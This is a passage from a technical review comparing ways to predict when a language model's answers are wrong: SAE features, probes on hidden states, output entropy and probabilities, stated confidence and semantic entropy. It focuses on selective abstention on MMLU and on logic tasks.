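Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, compared internal features with self-abstention on the same questions. When they withheld answers from Llama-3.1-8B using a score built from three SAE features, accuracy rose from 61.91 to 81.29 per cent. When they instead gave the model an "I don't know" option, accuracy rose only to 63.67 per cent. But the model answered 52.8 per cent of the questions under the feature score and 91.2 per cent with the "I don't know" option. Most of the accuracy gap disappears when both methods answer the same share of questions.

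The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the same features are active when a model is uncertain and when it is wrong, and the abstention result was a by-product. How they found the features affects which errors the score can detect.

### Sorting answers by confidence and correctness

Patel and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions covering 57 subjects. They split its 14,042 test questions into halves of 7,021, one for finding features and one for checking the results. For each question they recorded whether the model's most probable option was right and the entropy of the four option probabilities, which can range from 0 to 1.39.

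They labelled the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy "confident" and the quarter with the highest "uncertain", and left out the middle half. Each feature then went through two comparisons:

- uncertain right answers against confident right answers. All of these answers are right, so a feature that is more active on the uncertain ones should have something to do with uncertainty.
- confident wrong answers against confident right answers. The model is confident in all of these, so a feature that is more active on the wrong ones should have something to do with error.

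Uncertain wrong answers enter neither comparison.

For each comparison, the researchers used the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether the true AUROC could be 0.5 (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024, *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*). Here, the AUROC measures how well the feature's activation separates the two groups. For example, a feature with activations of 0, 2.1 and 3.0 on three uncertain questions and 0, 0 and 1.5 on three confident ones has an AUROC of 0.78.

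Patel and colleagues also computed an effect size, Cohen's d, which is the difference between the group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation:

d = (μ₁ − μ₂) / s

In the example, d is 0.96. A feature passed a comparison if it was more active in the uncertain or wrong group and the test gave p < 0.05. The researchers then sorted the features by which comparisons they passed.

| Group of features | Passes on uncertainty | Passes on error | Llama | Gemma |
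|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | yes | no | 700 | 7,766 |
| Pure incorrectness | no | yes | 255 | 3,778 |
| Confounded | yes | yes | 102 | 934 |

"Pure" refers only to these two comparisons. The researchers note that a pure uncertainty feature may also respond to something else, such as the question's difficulty or subject. The largest effect size among pure uncertainty features was above 6. Effect sizes in the other two groups were all below 0.8. An effect size of 0.8 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71 if the activations follow bell curves of equal width.

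The groups are less distinct than their names suggest, because a feature with a real but weak relation to error or uncertainty can miss p < 0.05. Patel and colleagues repeated the sorting with all questions included, calling those below the median entropy confident and the rest uncertain. For Llama, 90.2 per cent of the confounded features kept their label, but only 38.7 per cent of the pure uncertainty features and 7.5 per cent of the pure incorrectness features did. Most of the pure incorrectness features became confounded, and the confounded group grew to 4.6 times its original size. The researchers reply that the stricter cutoff isolates the cleanest examples of each kind. But many of the "pure" features may have been related to both error and uncertainty, and the first sorting may have used too few questions to show it.

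Some features may also have passed by chance. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 features had no relation to error, about 250 would still pass a two-sided test at 0.05 in the wanted direction. For Llama, 357 features passed the comparison on error. Plaut and colleagues, who ran 260 tests of this kind, required p < 0.0001. They based this threshold on the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 0.05 by the number of tests.

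Features that passed by luck would distort the counts in the table, but they can't explain the abstention results. The researchers measured abstention on the other half of the questions, where such features would predict nothing.

### What suppressing the features did

To find out what each group of features does, Patel and colleagues switched features off while the model ran. At the last token of the prompt, they set a feature's activation to zero and removed its contribution from the hidden state x:

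x′ = x − a · v

Here a is the feature's activation and v is its direction. The rest of the hidden state is unchanged, including anything the SAE doesn't capture. The researchers tested up to five features per layer in each group, starting with those with the largest effect sizes.

Suppressing a single pure uncertainty feature lowered accuracy by as much as 10.21 percentage points in Llama and 8.70 in Gemma. The largest drops came in the late layers. Llama's largest drop came from suppressing a feature in its last layer, where almost the only step left is to turn the hidden state into token scores, so a change there affects the answer directly.

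Some features in the group mattered less. For Llama, 63 of the 160 features tested lowered entropy without lowering accuracy when each was suppressed alone. Suppressing all 63 together lowered average entropy by 0.38 and hardly changed accuracy.

Suppressing pure incorrectness features had almost no effect on accuracy. For Llama, 68 per cent of the 137 features tested left accuracy nearly unchanged, and the average change was −0.03 points. For Gemma, the average change over 195 features was −0.01 points.

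A feature can track errors without causing them, which makes this result less surprising. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that how a feature's activation varies with a model's output doesn't in general determine how changing the feature affects that output. In their tests on GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, when suppressing a single feature had an effect, predictions based on such correlations got the direction of the effect right in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases. Predictions from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the hidden state, were right in 91 to 97 per cent.

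A feature used for abstention only has to predict errors, because the operator reads it without changing it. The pure incorrectness features failed at this too, since classifiers trained on their activations performed close to chance at every layer.

The study's main suppression result came from the confounded features. The researchers screened them in the same way, which left 55 for Llama and 39 for Gemma, and suppressed all the features in each set together. As a control, they did the same with random active features that had passed the same screen. These are the results on the held-out questions.

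| Features suppressed | Llama accuracy | Llama average entropy | Gemma accuracy | Gemma average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.91% | 0.824 | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Random | 61.96% | 0.818 | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Confounded | 63.01% | 0.205 | 67.85% | 0.278 |

The evidence is thin for Patel and colleagues' conclusion that confounded features harm output quality. Suppression gave Llama about 77 more correct answers out of 7,021 and Gemma about 14 more. Gemma's gain could be chance if suppression changed more than about 50 of its answers. The conclusion also applies only to features that passed the screen. Of Llama's 102 confounded features, 43 lowered accuracy when suppressed alone. When the researchers screened only for lower entropy, 86 features passed, and suppressing them together cut accuracy by 10.78 points.

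The large drop in entropy isn't obviously an improvement. Entropy is about 0.20 when the model gives one option a probability of 95 per cent and another 5 per cent. Llama's average after suppression was close to that, but it still got 37 per cent of the questions wrong. Someone who wants to know when to distrust the model may be worse off, because the entropy no longer reflects how often it fails. The researchers don't report how well entropy ranked the answers after suppression.

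The effect carried over to other multiple-choice tests. The researchers suppressed features found on MMLU while the models answered ARC-Challenge and RACE, a reading comprehension test. They also suppressed features found on RACE while the models answered MMLU. Accuracy rose by 0.16 to 0.81 points in all six combinations of model and test.

### Abstaining with three features

For abstention, Patel and colleagues read the model's features without changing the model. At each layer of Llama, they trained a logistic regression that used the activations of one group of features to predict whether the answer was right. They trained it on the half of the questions used to find the features. The best classifier used the three confounded features at layer 18 of 32 and had an AUROC of 0.787 on the held-out half.

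The classifier has three weights and one constant, fitted to about 7,000 graded questions, so it can't overfit much. But the researchers appear to have chosen layer 18 by its score on the same questions they used for the abstention results. The resulting bias is probably small, because with this many questions the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.005.

The next table shows the results when the operator withholds every answer scored below a threshold. The coverages and accuracies are published figures, and the other columns are calculated from them.

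| Threshold | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Right / wrong answers given | Right / wrong answers withheld | Rejection precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 61.91% | 4,347 / 2,674 | 0 / 0 | – |
| 0.30 | 89.6% | 65.98% | 4,152 / 2,141 | 195 / 533 | 73% |
| 0.40 | 76.8% | 70.96% | 3,824 / 1,565 | 523 / 1,109 | 68% |
| 0.50 | 64.4% | 75.90% | 3,432 / 1,090 | 915 / 1,584 | 63% |
| 0.60 | 52.8% | 81.29% | 3,015 / 694 | 1,332 / 1,980 | 60% |
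| 0.70 | 42.8% | 86.55% | 2,599 / 404 | 1,748 / 2,270 | 56% |
| "I don't know" option | 91.2% | 63.67% | 4,076 / 2,326 | 271 / 348 | 56% |

At 52.8 per cent coverage, the features remove about 1,980 of the 2,674 wrong answers, but also about 1,332 right answers, nearly a third of all the model's right answers.

The scores work fairly well as probabilities. Of the answers scored below 0.30, 27 per cent were right, compared with 45 per cent between 0.40 and 0.50, 59 per cent between 0.60 and 0.70, and 87 per cent above 0.70. An operator can therefore use the rule described earlier to set a threshold. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the rule gives 0.75. The closest of the five thresholds in the table, 0.70, does give the highest total, 1,387 points, compared with −3,675 for answering everything and −2,902 for self-abstention.

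### The same comparison at matched coverage

The model answered 91.2 per cent of the questions when it could choose "I don't know", so the features should be judged at the same coverage. Patel and colleagues give no result at 91.2 per cent, but the nearest is at 89.6 per cent, where selective accuracy is 65.98 per cent.

We can estimate how accurate the remaining answers would be if the features had withheld 619 answers, as self-abstention did. At 89.6 per cent coverage, about 73 per cent of the answers the features withheld were wrong. At that rate, withholding 619 would remove about 453 wrong answers and 166 right ones, leaving 4,181 right answers out of 6,402, or 65.3 per cent. That is about 1.6 percentage points higher than self-abstention, compared with a gap of 17.6 points between the two headline figures.

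The estimate can't be far off. To raise coverage from 89.6 to 91.2 per cent, the operator lowers the threshold until 109 of the 728 withheld answers are released. Selective accuracy is then between 64.9 per cent, if all 109 are wrong, and 66.6 per cent, if all are right, which is a gain of 1.2 to 2.9 points over self-abstention. A perfect signal would reach only 67.9 per cent at this coverage, a gain of 4.2 points.

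At the one coverage where the two can be compared, the features rank answers better than the model's own choice to decline. The difference is easier to see in the withheld answers. At nearly equal coverage, about 73 per cent of the answers withheld using the features were wrong, compared with 56 per cent of those the model withheld itself. Withholding at random would give 38 per cent. With the features, the share of withheld answers that were wrong falls to 56 per cent only at a threshold of 0.70, which withholds more than six times as many answers as the model did.

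### What the fifth option may have changed

Like the earlier estimate for GPT-4o, the figure of 56 per cent assumes that the extra option didn't change the model's other answers. If so, every right answer missing from the total is among the 619 the model withheld. Selective accuracy, and therefore the gain of 1.6 points, doesn't depend on this assumption.

Rejection precision is sensitive to small changes in the model's accuracy on the questions it still answers. Suppose the extra option made the model switch from a right answer to a wrong one on 1 per cent of those questions, or 64. Then only 207 of the declined questions would have had right answers, and rejection precision would be 67 per cent, much closer to the features' 73 per cent.

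Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, give some support for the assumption. They added an "Unknown" option to 500 MMLU questions for three commercial models. The models chose it 1.4 to 2.4 per cent of the time, and the share of all questions they got right fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. The option therefore probably changed few other answers, unless gains and losses cancelled out.

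Smaller models are less reliable. In *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026), SmolLM2-1.7B declined 7.1 per cent of ARC-Challenge questions when a "Cannot be determined" option was added, yet the share of all questions it got right rose by 1 point. Withholding answers cannot raise that share, so some of the other answers must have changed. The model chose its answers with some randomness, which may account for the change.

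A different decline option might also have done better. Patel and colleagues report only one version, and Kumaran and colleagues found with Gemma that how often a model declines can depend heavily on the wording. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) compared "I don't know" with "None of the above" as a way for a model to stop selecting options on questions with several right ones. Llama 3 8B found exactly the right set 17.6 per cent of the time with "I don't know" and 19.9 per cent with "None of the above".

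Training matters as well. Patel and colleagues call their model Llama-3.1-8B, without the "Instruct" that marks Meta's chat version. If they used the base model, it had no chat training and probably little practice in declining questions. When Ling and colleagues gave Gemma 4 models true-or-false logic questions, the smaller chat versions chose "Unknown" more often than the base versions did. But many refusals on such questions were unnecessary. The three commercial models declined about a third of them, and when they had to answer the same questions, they got about 66 per cent right. A chat model might therefore decline more often than Llama did here without being better at choosing which questions to decline.

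The operator could also have used the model's probability for the fifth option, "I don't know", as a score. A program could withhold the answer whenever that probability passes a threshold, even if another option is more probable. Varying the threshold would trace a curve, which could be compared with the features at any coverage. Patel and colleagues tested only one point, where the model abstains if "I don't know" is the most probable option.

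### The missing comparison with output entropy

The entropy of the option probabilities is a stronger baseline. Patel and colleagues report that it predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.805, slightly better than the 0.787 of the three features. They don't report how accurate the model would be if a program withheld the answers with the highest entropy.

We can estimate this from the AUROCs with the same bell-curve method we used for GPT-4o. For the features, an AUROC of 0.787 implies a selective accuracy of 80.9 per cent at 52.8 per cent coverage, close to the measured 81.29 per cent. For entropy, the same calculation gives about 82.3 per cent. At 91.2 per cent coverage, the estimated difference between the two is about 0.2 points. The method is too rough to show which signal would be more accurate, since it overestimates the features' accuracy at 89.6 per cent coverage by about a point.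 But entropy would probably have beaten the "I don't know" option by about as much as the features did.

Plaut and colleagues had already shown that a threshold on output probabilities can work in this setting. They withheld a model's answer when its highest option probability fell below the threshold, and they needed only 20 graded questions to set it. On five multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, they gave 1 point for a right answer and took off 2 for a wrong one. With the threshold, the chat version of Llama 3 8B, a close relative of Patel and colleagues' model, went from −24.3 to 10.3 points per 100 questions.

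On the same scale, Llama in Patel and colleagues' experiment scores −14.3 when it answers everything, −8.2 with the "I don't know" option and 25.5 with the features at a threshold of 0.70. Self-abstention therefore gains about 6 points and the features about 40, compared with about 35 for output probabilities. We can't tell from these gains whether the features work better than the probabilities, because the questions and models differ and 0.70 is the threshold that turned out best of the five. The gains do suggest that much of the advantage over self-abstention comes from having an adjustable threshold, whichever signal is used.

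Researchers commonly compare internal signals with output probabilities. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the highest token probability as a baseline on MMLU with the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. A different score built from SAE features also did worse than this baseline. In *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Harshavardhan (2026) measured how strongly the active features in Gemma-2-2B pointed in opposing directions. On 400 trivia questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.808 for the highest token probability. The test may have favoured the probabilities, because Harshavardhan chose questions on which the model's sampled answers either mostly agreed or varied widely.

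The three features are also related to entropy. To count as confounded, a feature had to be more active on right answers with high entropy than on right answers with low entropy, so the selection favoured features that follow the output probabilities. The classifier may be recovering much of the information in the entropy from an earlier layer. Patel and colleagues do not report comparing a classifier trained on entropy alone with one trained on both entropy and the features, which would show whether the features add anything.

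They also don't report how well the three features separate confident wrong answers from confident right ones. An internal signal could help most here, because entropy is low for both. Confounded features passed the comparison on error, so they contain at least a little information about this difference. The pure incorrectness features, which the researchers selected for this contrast, predicted almost nothing. An error like the Adenauer answer could easily pass a threshold on any of these scores.

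Abstaining based on the features might be faster, because a program can read them at layer 18 and skip the remaining layers when it decides to withhold an answer. The saving would be small with single-letter answers, and Patel and colleagues didn't measure it.

### How far the result extends

The abstention results come from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, on one benchmark. Patel and colleagues repeated the feature search and suppression tests on Gemma-2-9B but give no abstention table for it. They report that the classifier also works on ARC-Challenge without retraining, but they give no figure. Neither model has more than about 9 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

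All the tests used multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter and the model's uncertainty can be read from four probabilities. Patel and colleagues read the features at the end of the prompt, but in free text the model may go wrong many words later. They note that features with no effect on multiple-choice answers might matter when the model reasons at length.

The features also depend on the SAE that defines them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting values. Each SAE had about 131,000 features, and only about 30 per cent of them were shared across SAEs. A search through another SAE for Llama might therefore find a different set of confounded features at layer 18, or none.

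Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that reappear from one training run to the next carry most of the information relevant to the model's predictions, while the others mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Because these three features predict errors so well, they may be among those that reappear, but nobody has checked.

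Patel and colleagues took their SAEs for Llama from *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which provides SAEs trained on the base model in two versions, with about 32,000 and 128,000 features per layer. They used the smaller version. An operator who wanted to use the larger one, or to run the chat model, would have to check that the three features still exist and still predict errors, and would probably have to refit the classifier on newly graded answers.

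## Do internal signals do better than the outputs?

Researchers who train probes often conclude that a model knows more than it shows, a phrase that Orgad and colleagues put in the title of their 2024 paper. The argument has three premises:

1. A probe can read from a model's activations whether its answer is right.
2. The probe's score ranks answers better than the model's outputs do.
3. The extra information isn't available in the text that the user sees.

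Few people dispute the first premise, since probes have separated right answers from wrong ones far better than chance on trivia, mathematics and code. The other two premises are less secure. For example, the three features that Patel and colleagues read from Llama ranked its answers slightly less accurately than the entropy of its option probabilities did.

In theory, the second premise is almost bound to hold. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, explain why for questions that a model answers with yes or no. The model's last hidden state h determines a margin m, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", and the sign of the margin determines the answer:

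h → m = u · h → "yes" if m > 0, otherwise "no"

Here u is a fixed vector. Each step can lose information but cannot add any, so the best possible reader of h does at least as well as the best reader of m, which in turn does at least as well as the best reader of the answer alone. But a real probe learns from a limited number of graded examples and may fall well short of the best reader. Its advantage also depends on which output it is compared with.

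### Against stated confidence

In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2027) asked five open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters to state their confidence before and after answering questions from nine benchmarks of factual recall, logic and mathematics. Kale also trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of each prompt asking for confidence.

Kale measured ranking by AUROC and calibration by expected calibration error (ECE). ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of answers grouped by confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each band. These are the differences between the best probe and the stated confidence, both measured after the answer.

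| Domain | Change in AUROC | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | +0.10 | −0.17 |
| Logic | +0.15 | −0.18 |
| Mathematics | +0.07 | −0.06 |

The probes therefore improved both ranking and calibration. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and better ranking raises the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.76, roughly as it did for factual recall. By the bell-curve method used earlier for GPT-4o, releasing the better-scored half of the answers would then raise selective accuracy from about 61 per cent to about 69.

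Stated confidence is a weak baseline, however. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, it trailed calibrated token probabilities by about as much as it trails the probes in Kale's. Kale doesn't compare the probes with token probabilities, which might have done at least as well. The results also cover only open models, because Kale could not read the activations of GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Kale's main proposal aims to get some of the benefit of reading the answer without having to generate it. One probe learns to predict correctness from the hidden state after the answer. A second probe reads only the hidden state before the answer and learns to predict the first probe's score rather than a right-or-wrong label. On factual recall, AUROC was 0.696 for an ordinary question-only probe, 0.731 for the second probe and 0.756 for the probe that read the answer. On mathematics, the three figures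 were 0.634, 0.652 and 0.668. A score such as 0.8 may be a better training target than a right-or-wrong label because it separates reliable answers from lucky ones.

Better calibration alone helps abstention much less than better ranking of right and wrong answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast events from news articles. A probe read hidden states from the model's written reasoning. On 3,020 forecasts, the probe and the model's stated confidence ranked right and wrong answers almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093.

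Because the rankings are so similar, the accuracy-coverage curves should be almost the same. If 37 per cent of the forecasts are right, which is about this model's usual rate, the bell-curve method gives an accuracy difference of about 0.1 percentage points at 50 per cent coverage.

Calibration would still help an operator who sets the abstention threshold from the penalty for wrong answers. Forecasts that the model stated at about 75 per cent were right only 44 per cent of the time. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, a forecast at 75 per cent should break even, but these lose 1.24 points on average. The operator could fix this without access to activations by recalibrating the stated confidence on graded forecasts.

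Sarfati and colleagues also tested two models that they had not trained for forecasting. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783, against 0.691 for stated confidence. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the figures were 0.768 and 0.669. But the reasoning that the probes read sometimes already contained the model's answer or a probability. Without those cases, only GLM-4.5-Air showed a clear gain in AUROC, of 0.110 (interval 0.069 to 0.149). The gain for GLM-4.7-Flash was 0.055, with an interval that included zero, and only 423 forecasts remained. ECE fell sharply for both models.

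### Against output probabilities

In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared activations with output probabilities. In their simplest method, they averaged the hidden states at one layer over all the tokens of an output and trained a random forest to predict whether the output was right. They also gave the random forest the output's probability, but leaving it out made almost no difference.

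Their measure, EURO, scores the decisions that follow from a confidence score. If u is the confidence an operator requires before releasing an answer, then

EURO(u) = [(1 − u) · R + u · W] / [(1 − u) · R_all + u · W_all]

R is the number of right answers released, out of R_all right answers in total, and W is the number of wrong answers withheld, out of W_all wrong answers in total. For the ten answers scored by signal A, a requirement of 0.75 releases five of the six right answers and withholds three of the four wrong ones, which gives a EURO of 0.78. Withholding everything would give 0.67, and releasing everything would give 0.33.

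Averaging over all values of u gives AUC-EURO. A useless score can do fairly well on this measure. For example, a constant confidence of 0.5 gets 0.75 if half the answers are right. These are the averages over six open models.

| Task | Raw output probability | Best recalibrated probability | Best activation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Tool calls | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
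| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

EURO uses scores as they are, so calibration affects it, and recalibrating the probabilities improved their results. But the recalibrated probabilities were at least as well calibrated as the best activation methods. The activation methods' remaining advantage must therefore come mostly from separating right and wrong outputs better.

The large gain on tool calls may be partly due to the choice of baseline. Subramani and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens, which penalises long calls in a way that recalibration can't undo. Averaging over tokens would have given a stronger baseline. MMLU answers have only one token, so they avoid this problem, and the gain there was 0.04. On summaries, internal and output signals performed almost equally well. The researchers counted a summary as right if its wording overlapped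 enough with a reference summary, which is a rough measure of accuracy.

Subramani and colleagues point out that their curve isn't a risk-coverage curve. At a given u, each method releases every output that passes its own threshold, so two methods may have different coverage.

Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, did measure AURC, which compares signals at every coverage. They looked at how a hidden state develops through the layers. Each layer contains a small network, the MLP, that adds a vector m to the hidden state. The researchers added up these vectors layer by layer and described the resulting path by its geometry, for instance by how directly it leads to its end:

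coherence after layer ℓ = ‖m₁ + … + m_ℓ‖ / (‖m₁‖ + … + ‖m_ℓ‖)

If the first layer adds (1, 0) and the second adds (0, 1), the path has length 2 and ends 1.41 from its start, so its coherence is 1.41/2 = 0.71. If the second layer instead adds (−0.5, 0), it partly undoes the first, and coherence falls to 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. Other measures describe how sharply the path turns and whether a layer's update points against the final direction.

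The probe is a logistic regression that combines these measures from all layers with the highest option probability. Eusebi and colleagues compared it with that probability alone, for nine models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the probe's reduction in AURC, multiplied by 100, so a positive number means the probe did better.

| Benchmark | Median reduction | Range over nine models |
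|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.96 | −0.20 to 21.83 |
| CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 0.27 | −0.18 to 0.83 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.71 | 0.28 to 5.32 |
| HaluDial (choosing a reply in a dialogue) | 5.41 | 3.94 to 11.45 |
| HaluSum (choosing a summary) | 16.54 | 9.65 to 21.06 |

The probe did better than the option probability in 41 of 45 cases, but the gain depended heavily on how badly the option probability did. The largest gain, for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, brought AURC down from 50.51 to 28.68. Unless this model got more than half of the questions wrong, its option probability was no better than withholding answers at random.

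The probability may rank so poorly because of a simple fault. If a model is biased towards the letter A, for example, it assigns A a high probability whether or not A is right, and a trained classifier could learn to correct for that. A classifier trained on only the four option probabilities might also learn to do so, but Eusebi and colleagues don't describe such a baseline. Their probe also took the option probability as an input, so the results show the value of adding internal information to an output signal, not of replacing that signal.

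### Combining internal signals with sampled answers

Semantic entropy is a stronger baseline than a single probability because it draws on several complete answers. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) compared semantic entropy with a probe that read only the question. Four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA. The researchers also fitted a logistic regression on two scores, one from the probe and one from an entropy-based method.

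Their measure is the excess AURC, which is the AURC minus the lowest AURC that any ranking of the same answers could achieve. Lower values are better. The table averages the results over the four models.

| Signal | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.217 | 0.245 | 0.260 |
| Probe | 0.103 | 0.186 | 0.236 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.094 | 0.164 | 0.206 |
| Probe and mean log-probability | 0.099 | 0.177 | 0.236 |
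| Probe and semantic entropy | 0.078 | 0.162 | 0.224 |

The probe clearly beat mean log-probability but did somewhat worse than semantic entropy on every benchmark. It used much less computation than semantic entropy, which needed ten additional answers per question. Adding the probe to semantic entropy improved results on TriviaQA, barely changed them on BioASQ and worsened them on MedicalQA. Each test set had only about 150 questions, and the standard errors for individual models were about 0.01 to 0.04, so small differences could be due to chance.

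The benefit of combining the probe with semantic entropy also varied by model. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B often gave the same answer all ten times. As a result, many right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of zero, and no threshold could separate them. The probe tended to rate the wrong ones as riskier, and adding it cut Qwen's excess AURC from 0.094 to 0.046. For Llama 3.2 3B, semantic entropy already worked well, and adding the probe made the results slightly worse, raising excess AURC from 0.045 to 0.055.

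Combining the probe with semantic entropy sometimes did much worse than using the better of the two alone, which should rarely happen. For Ministral 8B on MedicalQA, semantic entropy had an excess AURC of 0.161, the probe 0.303 and the combination 0.271. This is probably because Phillips and colleagues trained the combining formula on the same questions as the probe, so the formula gave the probe too much weight. They acknowledge a mild bias of this sort. An operator can avoid it by fitting the formula to probe scores on questions that weren't used to train the probe.

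*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports another difficulty with a probe that combined 24,576 numbers from the hidden states with only a handful of features of the question and text. Those few features received about 0.01 per cent of the total weight, and the probe scored much like one without them. Compressing the hidden states first made it possible for the other features to influence the probe.

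Which signal performs better can also depend on whether the test includes refusals. Sadeghi and Becker compared a hidden-state probe with the entropy of the first output token. Over all questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.15 higher than entropy's in a LLaMA model and 0.11 higher in Gemma. The two were about equal in Qwen, where using both added 0.07. But in one of their comparisons, adding the probe to entropy raised AUROC by 0.30, 0.16 and 0.38 in the three models with refusals included, and changed it by 0.12, −0.07 and 0.17 without them. Detecting refusals is of little use for abstention, because the operator can already see that the model has declined.

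### A test for concealed knowledge

None of these comparisons explains why a probe sometimes does better. The outputs may lack the information the probe uses, or they may contain it in a form that the usual abstention decision ignores. Villuri and colleagues designed a test to distinguish these two cases.

Models were given a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, yes or no. The 600 problems came from 30 proof structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. Every problem appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single edit. One edit swapped "the application" and "the module", so the false conclusion used almost the same words as the true one.

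Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" all 1,200 times, so it was right exactly half the time. Yet a probe trained on 29 of the proof structures and tested on the remaining one could tell true from false conclusions with an average AUROC of 0.964. Taken alone, these two results would suggest that the model represented whether a conclusion was true but did not report it.

The researchers then looked at the margin between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", which needs no training or activations. Its AUROC was 0.887. The margin was usually higher for true conclusions than for false ones, but it was always positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Most of the information had reached the output, but the fixed threshold at zero turned every margin into a "yes".

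Comparing the probe with the margin distinguishes three possible reasons for a model's failure:

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | ranks well | ranks well | move the threshold |
| Concealed knowledge | near chance | ranks well | read the activations |
| No knowledge found | near chance | near chance | none of these |

Moving the threshold raised Qwen's accuracy from 50.0 to 81.0 per cent. Four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.9 per cent, mainly by bringing the average margin close to zero. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy fell steadily as the margins moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the margin's ability to rank conclusions changed much less.

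The same figures can be used to compare abstention methods at matched coverage. Because the model always answered "yes", ranking true conclusions above false ones is the same as ranking right answers above wrong ones. If only the 600 answers with the largest margins had been released, 81.0 per cent would have been right, compared with about 90 per cent if the probe had chosen the 600. The output margin, which needs no probe, would therefore have achieved more than three quarters of the improvement, though the remaining 9 points are still worth having.

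In larger models, the gap almost disappeared:

| Model | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 (0.057 to 0.096) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 (0.001 to 0.019) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 (0.000 to 0.019) |

AUROCs this high left little room for a gap between the probe and the model's outputs. Any remaining difference may still matter, because it concerns the hardest cases. The probe gave the right verdict on 63.4 per cent of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model misjudged.

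Some of the probe's success came from detecting implausible sentences rather than from detecting whether the conclusion followed from the premises. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them. But when the false conclusion only swapped two roles, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The model must therefore have done some of the logical reasoning.

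Villuri and colleagues built a second task to rule out plausibility altogether. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model's task is to determine whether a given final position is correct. Each wrong position is the correct final position for some other path, so the position alone doesn't indicate whether it is correct. A control probe given only the positions had an AUROC of 0.500.

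On the spatial task, Qwen3-0.6B again always said "yes". On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so neither did much better than chance. This is a useful check that the method does not find hidden knowledge in every case. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a gap of 0.118, which is larger than any in the logic task. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most "hidden knowledge" is already in the output scores, but their spatial results suggest that the share may be smaller when a model has only partly worked out an answer.

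The margin also sometimes ranked conclusions almost perfectly backwards. When the prompt told the 4B model to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" otherwise, the margin's AUROC fell as low as 0.03. Moving the threshold cannot fix this. An operator with a few graded examples would notice the problem and could reverse the score, but one who trusted the output probabilities without checking would withhold the right answers.

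### Whether the text gives the same information

Villuri and colleagues next asked the models to write conclusions instead of judging them. The user then sees a full sentence and may be able to tell from it that the conclusion is wrong. The researchers predicted correctness from ten features of each written answer, such as its length, format and completeness. They tested both these predictions and the probes on problems whose proof structures were not in the training data.

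When a program labeled the answers by matching keywords, the ten features had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. Two large language models then graded the answers more carefully. With their grades, the features' AUROC for the 4B model was 0.947 under a strict standard and 0.970 under a lenient one, while the probe's was 0.818 and 0.837. Combining the features with the probe was no better than using the features alone.

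The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot in the output. Question difficulty could also be judged without internal signals. Before the model had written anything, four simple features, including the number of premises and prompt length, beat every probe.

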